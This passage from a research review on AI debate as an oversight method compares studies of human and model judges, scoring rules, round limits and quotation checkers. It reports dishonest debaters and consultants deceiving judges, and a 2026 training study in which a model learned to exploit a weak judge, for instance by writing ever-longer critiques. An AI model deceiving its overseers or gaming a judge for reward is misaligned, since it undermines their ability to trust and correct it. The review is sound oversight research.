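Better judges, better pay or more practice might each prevent some of these mistakes. Studies with human judges have handled all three differently. Michael and colleagues relied on debaters (15 of their 19 participants had competed), while Khan and colleagues hired outsiders and dismissed the weakest. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges who already had opinions. They screened 650 people on Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and kept 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges heard GPT-4o argue about questions such as whether home-made masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one session, so that judging one debate could not affect how they judged another.

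| Study | Judges | Selection | Pay and motivation | Practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees, who also debated | Mostly experienced debaters | Hourly pay whatever the score; a leaderboard | Correct answer after every debate; group feedback sessions |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 workers from an annotation company | Cut from 30 by agreement and quality of explanation | $35 an hour | A training week of 24 easy questions with answers; no answers afterwards |
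| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people from Prolific | Mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 | Paid; a written justification for each verdict | On average 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 people | No expertise in the topics | Turns of at most 100 words, to hold attention | One session each |

### Choosing the judges

Khan and colleagues hired 30 fluent English speakers whom the annotation company had vetted for general reasoning. After their training week, the workers spent another week on 24 hard questions without learning the answers. The team then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the group's consensus and everyone whose written explanations it rated as low quality, nine people in total. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight, so only one or two people can have been removed for poor explanations alone.

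The team had the correct answers but chose not to select judges by accuracy, because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. An overseer could not measure judges' accuracy on such questions, so an experiment that selected for it would overstate how well debate works. For the same reason, the team trained judges on easy questions about articles from the magazine Slate, while the main test used hard questions about fiction. The judges therefore never saw correct answers to the kind of question they would be tested on. When the team checked accuracy after the selection, the workers ranked in much the same order as they had by agreement.

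Agreement can stand in for accuracy only while the consensus is usually right. Suppose the consensus is right on a share c of questions and a judge on a share p, and their mistakes are unrelated. The judge then agrees with the consensus on a share

pc + (1 − p)(1 − c).

If the consensus is right 95% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy agrees with it on 86% of questions and a judge with 70% accuracy on 68%, so the filter keeps the better judge. If the consensus is right only 40% of the time, they agree with it on 42% and 46%, and the filter keeps the worse one. A consensus that is usually wrong is unlikely with obscure science fiction but a real danger on subjects with popular misconceptions, such as those Carro and colleagues used, where only 41% of judges in the debate group had the right answer beforehand.

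Nobody knows how much the selection raised these judges' 88% score under debate. If the nine rejected workers had also judged and scored 10 points below the others, the average would have been 3 points lower.

The choice of judges may affect accuracy more in consultancy than in debate. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views were right in 71% of debates and 56% of consultancies, while sceptics were right in 69% and 64%. The debate advantage was therefore about 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 for sceptics, with the same advisers and the same set of claims. The difference between those advantages could be due to chance, which would produce one that large about one time in ten if the sessions are treated as independent. The two pools of judges also differed slightly, since the team kept 448 sessions of each kind and the averages per person imply that about 51 people judged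 debates while all 68 judged consultancies.

Both story-based studies suggest, though, that judges differ less from one another under debate than under consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' study, this was mainly because some people were much easier for a dishonest consultant to fool. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how much results depended on the judge. On GPT-4's consultancies, it predicts about 52% accuracy for a judge one standard deviation below average and 97% for a judge one standard deviation above. For GPT-4's debates, the figures are 60% and 90%. These estimates are rough because there were only 76 GPT-4 consultancies. If the pattern holds, an experimenter who recruits excellent judges should expect higher accuracy under both methods and a smaller advantage for debate.

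### Practice, feedback and tricks of the trade

Michael and colleagues told judges the correct answer after every debate so the judges would improve quickly. The researchers wanted to approximate what happens when both sides play as well as they can, but had only enough money and time for a few hundred sessions. They also held regular group meetings to review the debates that had gone wrong, and discussed each story only after everyone had finished with it.

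By the time these meetings became regular, the participants had plenty of experience with debates between people but much less with consultancy or AI advisers, so they mostly discussed consultancy and AI advisers. Judges learned to ask a consultant to extend a quotation, giving its line number, or to quote from a part of the story the consultant had not mentioned, even one picked at random. Judges also described a version of events in which the other answer was right. The consultant then had to look for evidence against it, and a dishonest consultant was more likely to make a mistake. With GPT-4, judges could ask for a summary of the whole story, because a model arguing for the wrong answer might reveal the right one.

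The meetings trained both sides. Dishonest consultants learned to reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or to seem as obliging as possible once a judge grew suspicious. GPT-4 took no part in the meetings, so only the judges could improve in the sessions with GPT-4. This may be one reason why GPT-4 so rarely deceived them, and why debate showed no advantage with AI advisers in that study. Such coaching also goes out of date quickly. The summary trick depended on how developers had trained a 2023 model, and it may not work on a newer one.

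With human advisers, practice probably favoured debate. The team added consultancy, the harder format, months after the debates began, so judges had less practice with it. This could explain some of debate's 10-point advantage. The result narrowly remained significant after the team allowed for differences between individual judges (p = 0.049), but this check did not allow for each judge improving over time.

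Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by having every judge work in all four formats (static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy) from the training week on, with six training questions for each format. Judges got no feedback on their verdicts after that week. They still had a lot of practice, since the team ran seven trial batches before the main test and collected 2,362 verdicts, or about 112 per judge. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% throughout the trials and the main test. Practice without feedback therefore seems to have had no large effect on accuracy, although changes in the debaters and questions between batches could have hidden a modest one.

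Partway through the experiment, 16 judges who had not been told their results answered a survey. Three quarters said debates were easier to judge than consultancies, and 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotations. None said they usually made up their mind after the first round.

### The score that judges misread

During the training week, Khan and colleagues also showed each judge an overall score based on the quadratic rule. The judges found it confusing, and many concluded that they could maximise it by being as confident as possible about every question.

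The mistake is understandable, because a more confident report scores better whenever the answer turns out to be right, and the training questions were easy enough that most answers probably were. Judges could enter at most 95%, so anyone who was right on 19 of 20 easy questions could honestly have entered the maximum every time. They would have learned a habit that worsens their scores on hard questions. A judge who is 70% sure but reports 95% raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to about 0.27.

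After the selection week, the team removed the score from the screen and instead told judges that their confidence should match how often they were right. It also had them play a calibration game on the forecasting site Metaculus for one or two hours at their usual wage. The score had never affected anybody's pay, so the problem was more with how it was explained than with the judges' incentives.

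Economists have studied the same difficulty with real money at stake. Under ordinary quadratic payments, people who dislike risk may report something closer to 50% to avoid a bad loss. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* removes this incentive by paying in chances of a prize. The experimenter draws a random number, and the forecaster wins the larger of two prizes if the forecast's error is smaller than that number. Anyone who prefers the larger prize wants the best chance of winning it, however cautious they are. If the error is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the random number lies between 0 and 1, someone who believes 70% has the best chance of winning, 79%, by reporting 70%.

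In theory this should work for almost everyone. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested it in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and found that people who received information about the incentives departed further from the truth. When participants chose among the sets of incentives that the rule offers, most did not pick the one that is best for them in theory. In their working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), more than 40% of reports were wrong and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently when the incentives were fully explained. People were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numbers behind the incentives. Efforts to correct the misunderstanding helped somewhat.

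The false reports tended towards the middle. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed this in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* by reanalysing the original data, but they did not rerun the experiment. The rule penalises this tendency only slightly. In the example above, reporting 60% instead of 70% lowers the chance of the prize from 79% to 78%, and reporting 50% guarantees a 75% chance whatever the outcome.

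Khan's judges made the opposite mistake and reported probabilities that were too extreme, so the economists' results can't be used to predict that debate judges will be too timid. Two of the economists' findings do carry over. People often misunderstand a correct scoring rule, and showing them more of its arithmetic can make things worse. Michael and colleagues showed their judges much of this arithmetic in a bar graph of the score their current probabilities would earn under each answer. Those judges were overconfident above 90%, but all of them had the graph, so there is no way to tell whether it helped.

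Experimenters may lose little by dropping the payment formula for online judges. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compares the binarized rule and another incentive scheme with simply asking people, without paying for accuracy. The theoretically superior methods did not always produce better data. Plain instructions and some calibration practice, the approach Khan and colleagues settled on, seem a sensible default.

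### Paying for accuracy

An accuracy bonus might make judges read more carefully and overlook fewer quotations. The best evidence on this comes from outside debate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) repeated an experiment with human raters, adding a bonus for accuracy. Raters who worked without AI help were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Among raters who had AI help, those with a bonus did slightly worse, but that difference could also be due to chance.

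This is weaker evidence against bonuses than it sounds. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of a few points, and closer attention could add only a few points to debate accuracy (at most 3 in one of the story-based studies and 6 in the other). Accuracy is also an indirect measure of effort. Raters may have tried harder and still failed because the task was too hard for them or the evidence was missing.

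One form of AI help, which gave raters search results and evidence, improved accuracy significantly when nobody had a bonus, but the improvement was no longer significant when both groups had one. This change could easily be noise, but the comparison resembles the one between debate and consultancy. It is therefore still a reason to offer judges the same incentives under both, since a more motivated judge might close part of the gap alone.

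*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a more unusual bonus. Participants had to work out when an AI assistant was wrong and explain their method. The researchers told one group that another AI would later imitate each person's method on different questions, and that anyone whose method raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points would earn £6. A judge is much less likely to find a method that works on new questions by luck than to get a verdict right by luck. However, the result takes a month or two, and the scheme pays only for methods that an AI can copy.

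### What comparisons between studies can show

None of the main debate experiments isolates the effect of pay or training on judges. Michael and colleagues paid everyone by the hour and invited the whole group to the feedback meetings. Khan and colleagues gave all their workers the same wage and training. The newer studies instead compared protocols, prior beliefs and ways of combining several judges. Other debate experiments may have randomly assigned judges to different pay or training.

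With GPT-4 as debater, judges were right 78% of the time in the study by Michael and colleagues and at least 86% of the time in the static debates of the first trial by Khan and colleagues. Pay for accuracy cannot explain the difference, because neither team offered it. Careful selection of judges might, but its effect cannot be separated in the data from the effects of other differences between the two setups.

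Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the earliest experiments on these stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, they had people who knew the passage write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading these arguments did not help judges. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about as well without any arguments as with them.

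Michael and colleagues point to the setup of the two experiments to explain the null result, though a reader might suspect careless or untrained judges. The judges in both experiments could look at the passage for 90 seconds, and may have learned more by skimming it than by reading the arguments. They could not question the debaters, who did not have to keep defending their claims for as long as the judge had doubts. Any of these differences could explain the result, and better pay would not have changed them.

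Comparisons between studies suggest that debate's advantage over consultancy does not require practised or specially selected judges. Debate beat consultancy by 9 or 10 points with university debaters as judges and human advisers, with vetted annotators, with people recruited for their views on COVID-19, and, less certainly, with the single-session judges of Carro and colleagues. Overall accuracy under debate varied far more, from 58% to 88%. However, the two studies with the lowest figures used real-world topics on which people had prior beliefs, so their judges may have been no worse than the others.

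A randomised trial would settle the matter, but it would have to be large, which helps explain why teams have not made it a priority. Suppose a bonus or a training course raised accuracy under debate from 88% to 91%, the most that perfect attention could have added in the study by Khan and colleagues. An experimenter would need about 1,600 verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level. At 11 minutes a verdict, the average in the COVID-19 study, and $35 an hour, judges' wages for both groups would come to about $21,000. Detecting a rise from 84% to 90% would take about 490 verdicts per group.

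These figures are minimums, because verdicts by the same person tend to resemble each other. The experimenter also has to randomise judges rather than individual debates, because the effects of training carry over from one debate to the next. Dividing 21 judges into two groups would leave 10 or 11 in each, and one or two unusually good judges could decide the result. Carro and colleagues had 507 participants in their study, so recruiting enough people is feasible. One session per judge would be enough to test a bonus or a page of instructions, but testing weeks of feedback would mean keeping a large group of judges for weeks.

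## Experiments on questioning debaters and controlling length

An experimenter can let judges question the debaters, or stop a debate when they have heard enough, without selecting or training anybody. These features are also easier to test than a training course, because the same person can judge one debate with the feature and the next without it. Khan and colleagues compared debates with and without questions in this way, but they tested the number of rounds only with model judges.

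### What the judge does on each turn

In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, the judge, Debater A and Debater B take turns once the opening statements are in. On each turn the judge does three things:

1. The judge writes up to 750 characters to the debaters. This may be a question, an account of how the judge reads the evidence so far, or a demand that one side prove a particular point.
2. The judge enters new probabilities, which both debaters can see.
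3. The judge pays a small penalty to continue, or stops, in which case the probabilities just entered become the verdict.

The judge's screen also lists the debaters' quotations in the order they appear in the story. New speeches are shown only after both debaters have submitted theirs, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away.

The team argues that the scoring rule gives judges no reason to misreport their beliefs to the debaters during the debate. This claim seems too strong, because only the final probabilities affect the score. A judge who privately puts 80% on A's answer loses nothing by announcing 50%, and might gain if the announcement makes both debaters work harder. Experimenters studying how beliefs change during a debate should therefore treat the probabilities reported before the end with some caution.

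In some of the pilots that began in autumn 2022, the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to end. Debaters were not always sure whether they had refuted a point, and an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Judges sometimes had basic confusions that nobody cleared up. Many of these debates also ended too early, because honest debaters, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing their case was to a judge who did not.

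The team abandoned the format for these reasons, but the pilots are weak evidence for letting judges ask questions. They produced impressions rather than accuracy figures, and the team changed two things together by preventing the judge from both speaking and deciding when to stop. A fixed number of rounds would have prevented the early endings even with a silent judge.

### Questions with the length held fixed

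Khan and colleagues separated the two features. All their sessions ran for three rounds, so a judge could question the debaters but not stop them. In an interactive debate the judge could make a statement after the first round and again after the second, and the debaters then took 30 to 60 seconds to produce their next arguments. The person who gave the verdict was not always the one who had asked the questions:

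| Format | Who asked questions | Who gave the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | A person |
| Interactive debate | The same person who gave the verdict | A person |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | A person |
| Interactive consultancy | The same person who gave the verdict | A person |
| Interactive debate with model judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Each model judge in turn |

Human judges were exactly as accurate in interactive debates as in static ones. This surprised the team, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards the points still in doubt.

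The result is consistent with questions having raised or lowered accuracy by several percentage points. The main test had 953 verdicts across four formats, or about 240 for each. With accuracy near 88% in both kinds of debate, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way, and somewhat more if verdicts by the same judge tend to be similar.

On a set of 400 questions about the stories, every model judge was less accurate after an interactive debate than after a static one. GPT-4-Turbo asked the debaters all the questions in the interactive debates, so the weaker judges read a conversation that a stronger model had steered and couldn't raise their own doubts. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo was also less accurate after interactive debates when it was the judge.

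Khan and colleagues did not test why. One possibility is that a question reveals which answer the questioner favours, and that a model reading the transcript later treats this as evidence. Khan's team had noticed this problem in the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected, where judges often said which answer they were leaning towards. They removed the judge's last message from those transcripts before using them to train a model judge.

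### Are questions still worth allowing?

Michael and colleagues gave two main reasons for letting the judge speak: debaters can learn what the judge believes and respond to it, and consultancy becomes a stronger and more realistic alternative to debate.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds because both debaters hear the question. If a judge asks where a conversation took place, the honest debater learns which quotation to look for, but the dishonest debater also learns which point to obscure. Questions improve accuracy only if the honest debater can make better use of them. The judge also has to know what to ask. In the debates that Khan's judges got wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater had left out a decisive quotation, and a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know that the quotation exists.

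Poor answers could also have cancelled the benefit of good questions. Khan and colleagues noticed in transcripts that debaters sometimes failed to engage with the judge, but they attributed only 5% of wrong debate verdicts, about three, to an unanswered concern. Even if all three came from interactive debates, better answers would have raised accuracy in those debates by little more than a percentage point. Skilled human debaters might answer good questions better than GPT-4-Turbo did, but neither team compared static and interactive debates between people.

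The second reason has more support. In consultancy there is no opponent to produce the missing evidence, so the judge's questions are the only check on a dishonest adviser. Debate beat consultancy in both versions of Khan's experiment, with a p-value of 0.001 in the static version and 0.048 in the interactive one. If each format had about 240 verdicts and the team used a standard test for comparing two percentages, these values correspond to a debate advantage of roughly 11 or 12 points without human questions and 6 or 7 points with them. Debate accuracy was the same in both versions, so the smaller advantage would have to come from higher accuracy in consultancy, where people seem to have asked more useful questions than GPT-4-Turbo.

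This estimate is rough, and a 5-point difference between the two kinds of consultancy could easily be due to chance. The team found no significant difference between static and interactive versions. Still, an experimenter who wants a fair comparison should let the human judge question the consultant, because a static consultancy with a model asking the questions may make debate look better than it is.

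Michael and colleagues also describe a use for interaction that neither experiment could measure. Their judges had to guess which answer a question's writer had marked as correct, so the right answer did not depend on the judge. When someone asks a deployed system for advice, the right answer can depend on that person's situation and aims, and the debaters may have to ask about these before committing to an answer. The team warns that debaters could exploit such a conversation by persuading the judge to frame the question in a way that works against the judge's own interests. A null result on science-fiction stories is weak evidence about either this risk or the benefit of asking.

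### How long judges let sessions run

Letting judges control the length of a debate also shows how much argument they think they need. The table gives averages for the four conditions in the study by Michael and colleagues. A quotation counts as new only if the debaters had not used it before.

| Condition | Rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | All text per round (characters) | Information per round (bits) | Judge's score |
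|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 2.7 | 362 | 1,319 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 402 | 1,004 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 3.8 | 127 | 1,188 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 4.2 | 169 | 926 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

The team describes human debates as 68% as long as consultancies, but this figure compares the number of rounds (2.7 to 4.0), and debaters wrote more per round than consultants did. Multiplying rounds by text per round gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy, so debate judges read only about a tenth less. The difference in evidence was larger, with debaters revealing about 980 characters of the story and consultants about 1,600, or 61% as much in debates.

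Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote so heavily because judges have no other reason to believe them. In a debate, even a claim without a supporting quotation gains some credibility when an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it. This explanation fits the figures for human advisers, though the team did not test it. GPT-4 quoted much less in either role, and judges complained that it was hard to get new passages from it, which probably prolonged those sessions.

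The information column measures how far each round moved the judge towards the correct answer. Going from 50% confidence in the correct answer to certainty counts as a gain of one bit, and moving towards the wrong answer counts as a loss. Human debates gained nine times as much per round as human consultancies. The measure penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that moderate differences in accuracy produce very large differences in score, so this ratio doesn't mean judges learned nine times as fast.

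If a judge always ends at 90% confidence and is right 84% of the time, the average gain over a 50/50 guess is 0.34 bits for the whole session. At 74% accuracy, the gain is only 0.02 bits, but a judge with the same accuracy who reported 74% confidence each time would gain 0.17 bits. Much of consultancy's apparent inefficiency may therefore come from judges who were too sure of wrong answers rather than from slow progress.

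Human debates scored 0.35 better than human consultancies on average, and consultancies lasted 1.3 rounds longer. Each extra round carries a penalty of 0.05, so length explains less than 0.07 of the difference, and the rest comes from the final probabilities.

### Stopping too soon

Some judges ended debates too early, so a low average number of rounds is not purely a sign of efficiency. A third of the wrongly judged debates ended either after one round, before the debaters could answer each other's opening statements, or just after the judge switched sides, before anyone could respond to the reasoning behind the switch.

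Michael and colleagues propose either making the judge wait at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of preferred answer, or rewarding correct verdicts more heavily. The compulsory round is the more precise remedy because, after a change of mind, it lets the debater who has just lost the judge's support respond to the judge's explanation. It could have corrected the verdict in at most eight of the 154 debates, which would have raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points if it caused no new mistakes.

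The team did not test the rule, and its data can't show whether longer debates make judges more accurate. Judges stop early when a question seems easy and continue when they are unsure, so the long debates are mostly about hard questions. Measuring the effect of an extra round would require assigning the number of rounds at random.

Khan and colleagues fixed debates at three rounds, partly to prevent early stopping. Three was the fewest that gave the debaters a reasonable exchange, with criticism in the second round and a defence in the third, and it let the judge speak twice. Of the 16 judges who answered their survey, 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

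When debaters write their final arguments simultaneously, neither can refute the other's, so a dishonest debater who knows which round is last has reason to save a false claim for it. If the judge can always ask for another round, any false claim might be exposed. Michael and colleagues therefore recommend that debaters always have to argue as if another round might follow. Requiring at least two rounds, with no announced maximum, would preserve this risk of exposure and still prevent the most hasty verdicts.

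An unanswered last word may matter less than this reasoning implies, at least with models. In sequential debates, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's final argument, but the first speaker can't reply. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous turns. Carro and colleagues nevertheless used simultaneous turns because their earlier work had suggested that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

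### From one round to six

Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six on 400 questions, with model judges and GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and consultant. Debate worked best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo remained an accurate judge as the debates grew longer, but the accuracy of weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo fell significantly after the second round. Consultancy became more accurate with more rounds. For these judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore larger in short sessions than in long ones.

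The team offers several explanations, with different amounts of support:

- Weak judges cannot weigh up a long exchange. The contrast between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo fits this, but extra rounds also meant more text, and the team did not vary the two separately.
- Dishonest debaters become more persuasive as a debate goes on. The team inferred this from the lack of improvement in accuracy.
- Honest debaters choose poor quotations, so they gain less from extra rounds than they should. This came from reading the debates that human judges got wrong. The team did not rerun the test with better quotations.
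- In consultancy, the judge defers less to the consultant after asking more questions. Here there is a direct measurement, since judges became less likely to believe honest and dishonest consultants alike as the rounds went on.

Another of the team's measurements seems to conflict with the idea that dishonest debaters become more persuasive. When GPT-4-Turbo rated draft arguments for persuasiveness, the dishonest debater's drafts scored lower in later rounds and the honest debater's scored higher. The two findings may both be true. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts did not get worse in long debates, so dishonest debaters may have become more persuasive only to weaker judges. The rating method also replaced the opponent's current argument with a stock sentence claiming victory. It therefore measured how persuasive a draft was when the opponent made no new argument, which is an easier test than facing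 a real reply.

An equal loss of trust in all consultants would not explain the rise in accuracy in consultancy, because the judge would lose correct verdicts on honest consultants as fast as it gained them on dishonest ones. Suppose a judge believes 95% of honest consultants and 85% of dishonest ones after one round. Its accuracy is the average of 95% and 15%, or 55%. If both rates of belief then fall by 10 points, accuracy is still 55%. If belief in honest consultants falls to 85% and belief in dishonest ones to 65%, accuracy rises to 60%. Since accuracy did rise, the extra rounds must have reduced belief in dishonest consultants more than in honest ones. The questions may have caused this, or consultants with weak cases may simply have run out of good quotations. A version with extra rounds but no questions would distinguish the two explanations.

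Kenton and colleagues reran part of this test in 2024 on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, science and logic, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. Cutting three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy in debate or consultancy. The consultancy result is a little surprising given Khan's, though three rounds may be too few for the improvement to show. The team considered the debate result a mildly bad sign for using debate in training, but thought that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack their opponents' earlier arguments.

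These results don't show how many rounds a human judge needs. Both tests used model judges from 2023 and early 2024, and the poorer ones had particular trouble with long transcripts. Human judges might lose concentration in a six-round debate, or they might get the quotation they had been waiting for.

### Rounds and word limits in 2026

Recent experiments have mostly kept the judge silent during debates. Kenton and colleagues left interactive debate out of their 2024 study because of Khan's null result. Carro and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds and had a judge ask questions only in consultancy, so their human results can't show whether questions would have made debate more effective.

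The number of rounds has received more attention, including recently in training experiments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The trained model earned reward for persuading the judge, so training could also reinforce tricks that fooled the judge. In the simplest version, the judge saw only a proposed solution. A second version added a critique, and a third added the solver's reply to the critique. The judge asked no questions in any version.

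When the team weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it faster, but adding the extra round could compensate. In Khan's experiments, by contrast, weak judges did worse with more rounds. Training may explain the difference, as Kenton's group had suggested in 2024, because here the solver practised its reply and earned reward for it, whereas Khan's debaters had only instructions. The judge could also see the whole mathematics problem and had no hidden story to reconstruct. The extra round may help only when models are trained, since Elasky and colleagues found no measurable loss when they removed rebuttals from debates between untrained models.

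Extra rounds can also help when there is no separate judge, but for a different reason. *When Order Matters* (2026) chose its number of rounds using a pilot with 50 difficult science questions, in which three models exchanged arguments and then decided by majority vote. Most of the gains in accuracy and agreement came by the fourth round. These models could revise their answers after each exchange, whereas debaters with assigned answers must keep defending them, so the pilot doesn't show how many rounds a judge should hear.

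Word limits can matter as much as round limits. Khan and colleagues told debaters to write arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words and found that GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, favoured the longer ones. In preliminary runs of the 2026 training study, critics without a word limit wrote more and more, and soon won on almost every problem because the judge preferred long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. However, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic sometimes needs more space to explain a real mistake clearly.

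Human judges seem less sensitive to length. One of Khan's trial batches compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, and human accuracy in static debates varied little from batch to batch. Over half of the surveyed judges said longer arguments were easier to judge, and most of the others saw no difference. A later batch gave consultants twice as many words as each debater, to check that debate did not win merely by showing the judge more text, and debate still did better than consultancy.

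## Tools that check the debaters' evidence

A judge who can't see the story can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, however many rounds or words the debaters get. Both story-based studies used software to check quotations. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with such a tool. They argue that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge couldn't find out.

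### How a quote checker works

The debater puts tags around each passage it claims to have taken from the story. A simple checker then does the following:

1. It converts the quotation and the story to lower case and strips out the punctuation, so that a stray capital or comma doesn't cause a mismatch.
2. It searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken run of words.
3. If it finds a match, it labels the quotation verified. If not, it labels it unverified.
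4. It passes the argument to the judge with the labels attached.

Khan's judges were told to trust only verified quotations. A passage in ordinary quotation marks, without the tags, also counted as unverified.

Suppose an invented story contains the sentence "The clerk said her brother had never sold the ship." Three debaters quote it:

| Quotation | Label | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Her brother had never sold the ship!" | Verified | Helpful, because the words and the meaning are both right |
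| "her brother never sold the ship" | Unverified | Unhelpful, because the debater is right about the story but dropped a word |
| "sold the ship" | Verified | Misleading, because the debater cut the word "never" |

Stripping punctuation can cause errors of its own. If a story reads "Was he sure? No. Doubt remained", the checker will verify the quote "no doubt remained", which reverses the story's meaning.

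In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge's screen highlighted the genuine quotations in each speech, and a side panel listed them in story order. The panel showed the judge which quotations came earlier in the story, which a label can't do. In the dispute over Teena's hike, it would have placed Eddie's lecture on isotopes after the passages about the walk. That is good evidence of when he gave the lecture, as long as the story runs in chronological order. The limit of 250 quoted characters a turn, roughly 40 words, stopped debaters from pasting in whole scenes, but it also restricted an honest debater who needed a longer passage to restore the context that an opponent had cut.

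### Quotations without arguments

To find out what quotations contribute, Khan and colleagues ran debate and consultancy with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. GPT-4-Turbo was both adviser and judge.

The judge was least accurate when it read arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy, which the team attributes to lying being easier without quotations. More surprisingly, the judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, because the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. The team still kept the arguments in its main experiments because they make a debate easier for people to follow and are closer to how language models are used in practice.

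This ablation measures the value of quotations more than the value of checking them. The arguments-only version removed both the quotations and the labels, and no version let debaters quote freely without the judge seeing labels. Some of the loss may therefore have come from missing information. Deleting only the labels and leaving the transcripts unchanged would measure what the checker itself contributes.

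This result also does not justify giving human judges quotations without arguments. A model judge may handle a list of disconnected excerpts better than a person, who might need an argument to see why an excerpt matters. For example, the debate about Teena depended on a quotation from her mother that means little until somebody explains that it shows the conversation took place at dinner.

The team also found that stronger debaters quoted more accurately. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were verified, while weaker models more often invented quotations or repeated old ones. Claude models quoted more often but in shorter fragments. Choosing the best of several drafts raised the number of verified quotations for every model. The team thinks accurate quotation is one reason GPT-4-Turbo won so many debates, but a model that quotes well probably argues well too, so the correlation doesn't establish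 that accurate quotation helped it win.

### What a verified label leaves open

A matching quote proves only that the words occur in the story, not who spoke them, whether the speaker was lying or what follows them. The judge depends on the opposing debater to supply this context.

Some correct answers are also not stated in any sentence of the source text. In a quarter of the debates that Khan's human judges got wrong, the coders thought the answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A checker may make such questions harder, because a debater defending a tempting wrong answer can show a verified quotation while the honest debater can offer only an inference.

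Model judges also sometimes ignore the labels. Khan and colleagues found that their judges gave some credit to unverified quotations despite instructions not to, and revised the prompts to reduce the problem. A blunter remedy is to delete unverified quotations before the judge sees them, so that the judge no longer decides whether to credit them. This penalizes honest debaters who misquote by a word, so the software should first return a failed quotation to the debater for correction.

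Outside reading comprehension, a checker needs a source of evidence other than a short story. Khan's team suggests that debates about mathematics might need simulators and those about physics might need experimental data. Evidence on a scientific question may be scattered across a large literature, and the team leaves open whether its approach would work there. A stronger model may also rely on knowledge from its training that it can't trace to any document.

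### A critic who checks the solution

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges assessed a solution to a problem rather than learning about a text they could not see. The team used 976 competitive-programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

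The proposer and the critic are copies of the same model, and they exchange speeches after the critic's first message. This is looser than the usual debate because the critic is free to agree. The consultancy is also looser, because the proposer defends the solution it produced and so doesn't have to argue for an answer it considers wrong. In two shorter versions, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's first message.

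The team reports macro-F1 instead of accuracy. A judge's F1 score for right solutions is the harmonic mean of two fractions: how many of the solutions it calls right are right, and how many of the right solutions it calls right. The score is low if either fraction is low. F1 for wrong solutions is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If three quarters of the solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because its F1 is 0.86 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones.

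The table gives differences in macro-F1 on a 100-point scale. "Checked" is the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which a review of the transcripts found that the judge tested the solution itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy | First critique minus solution alone | Checked: consultancy | Checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99% | 98% |
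| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67% | 53% |

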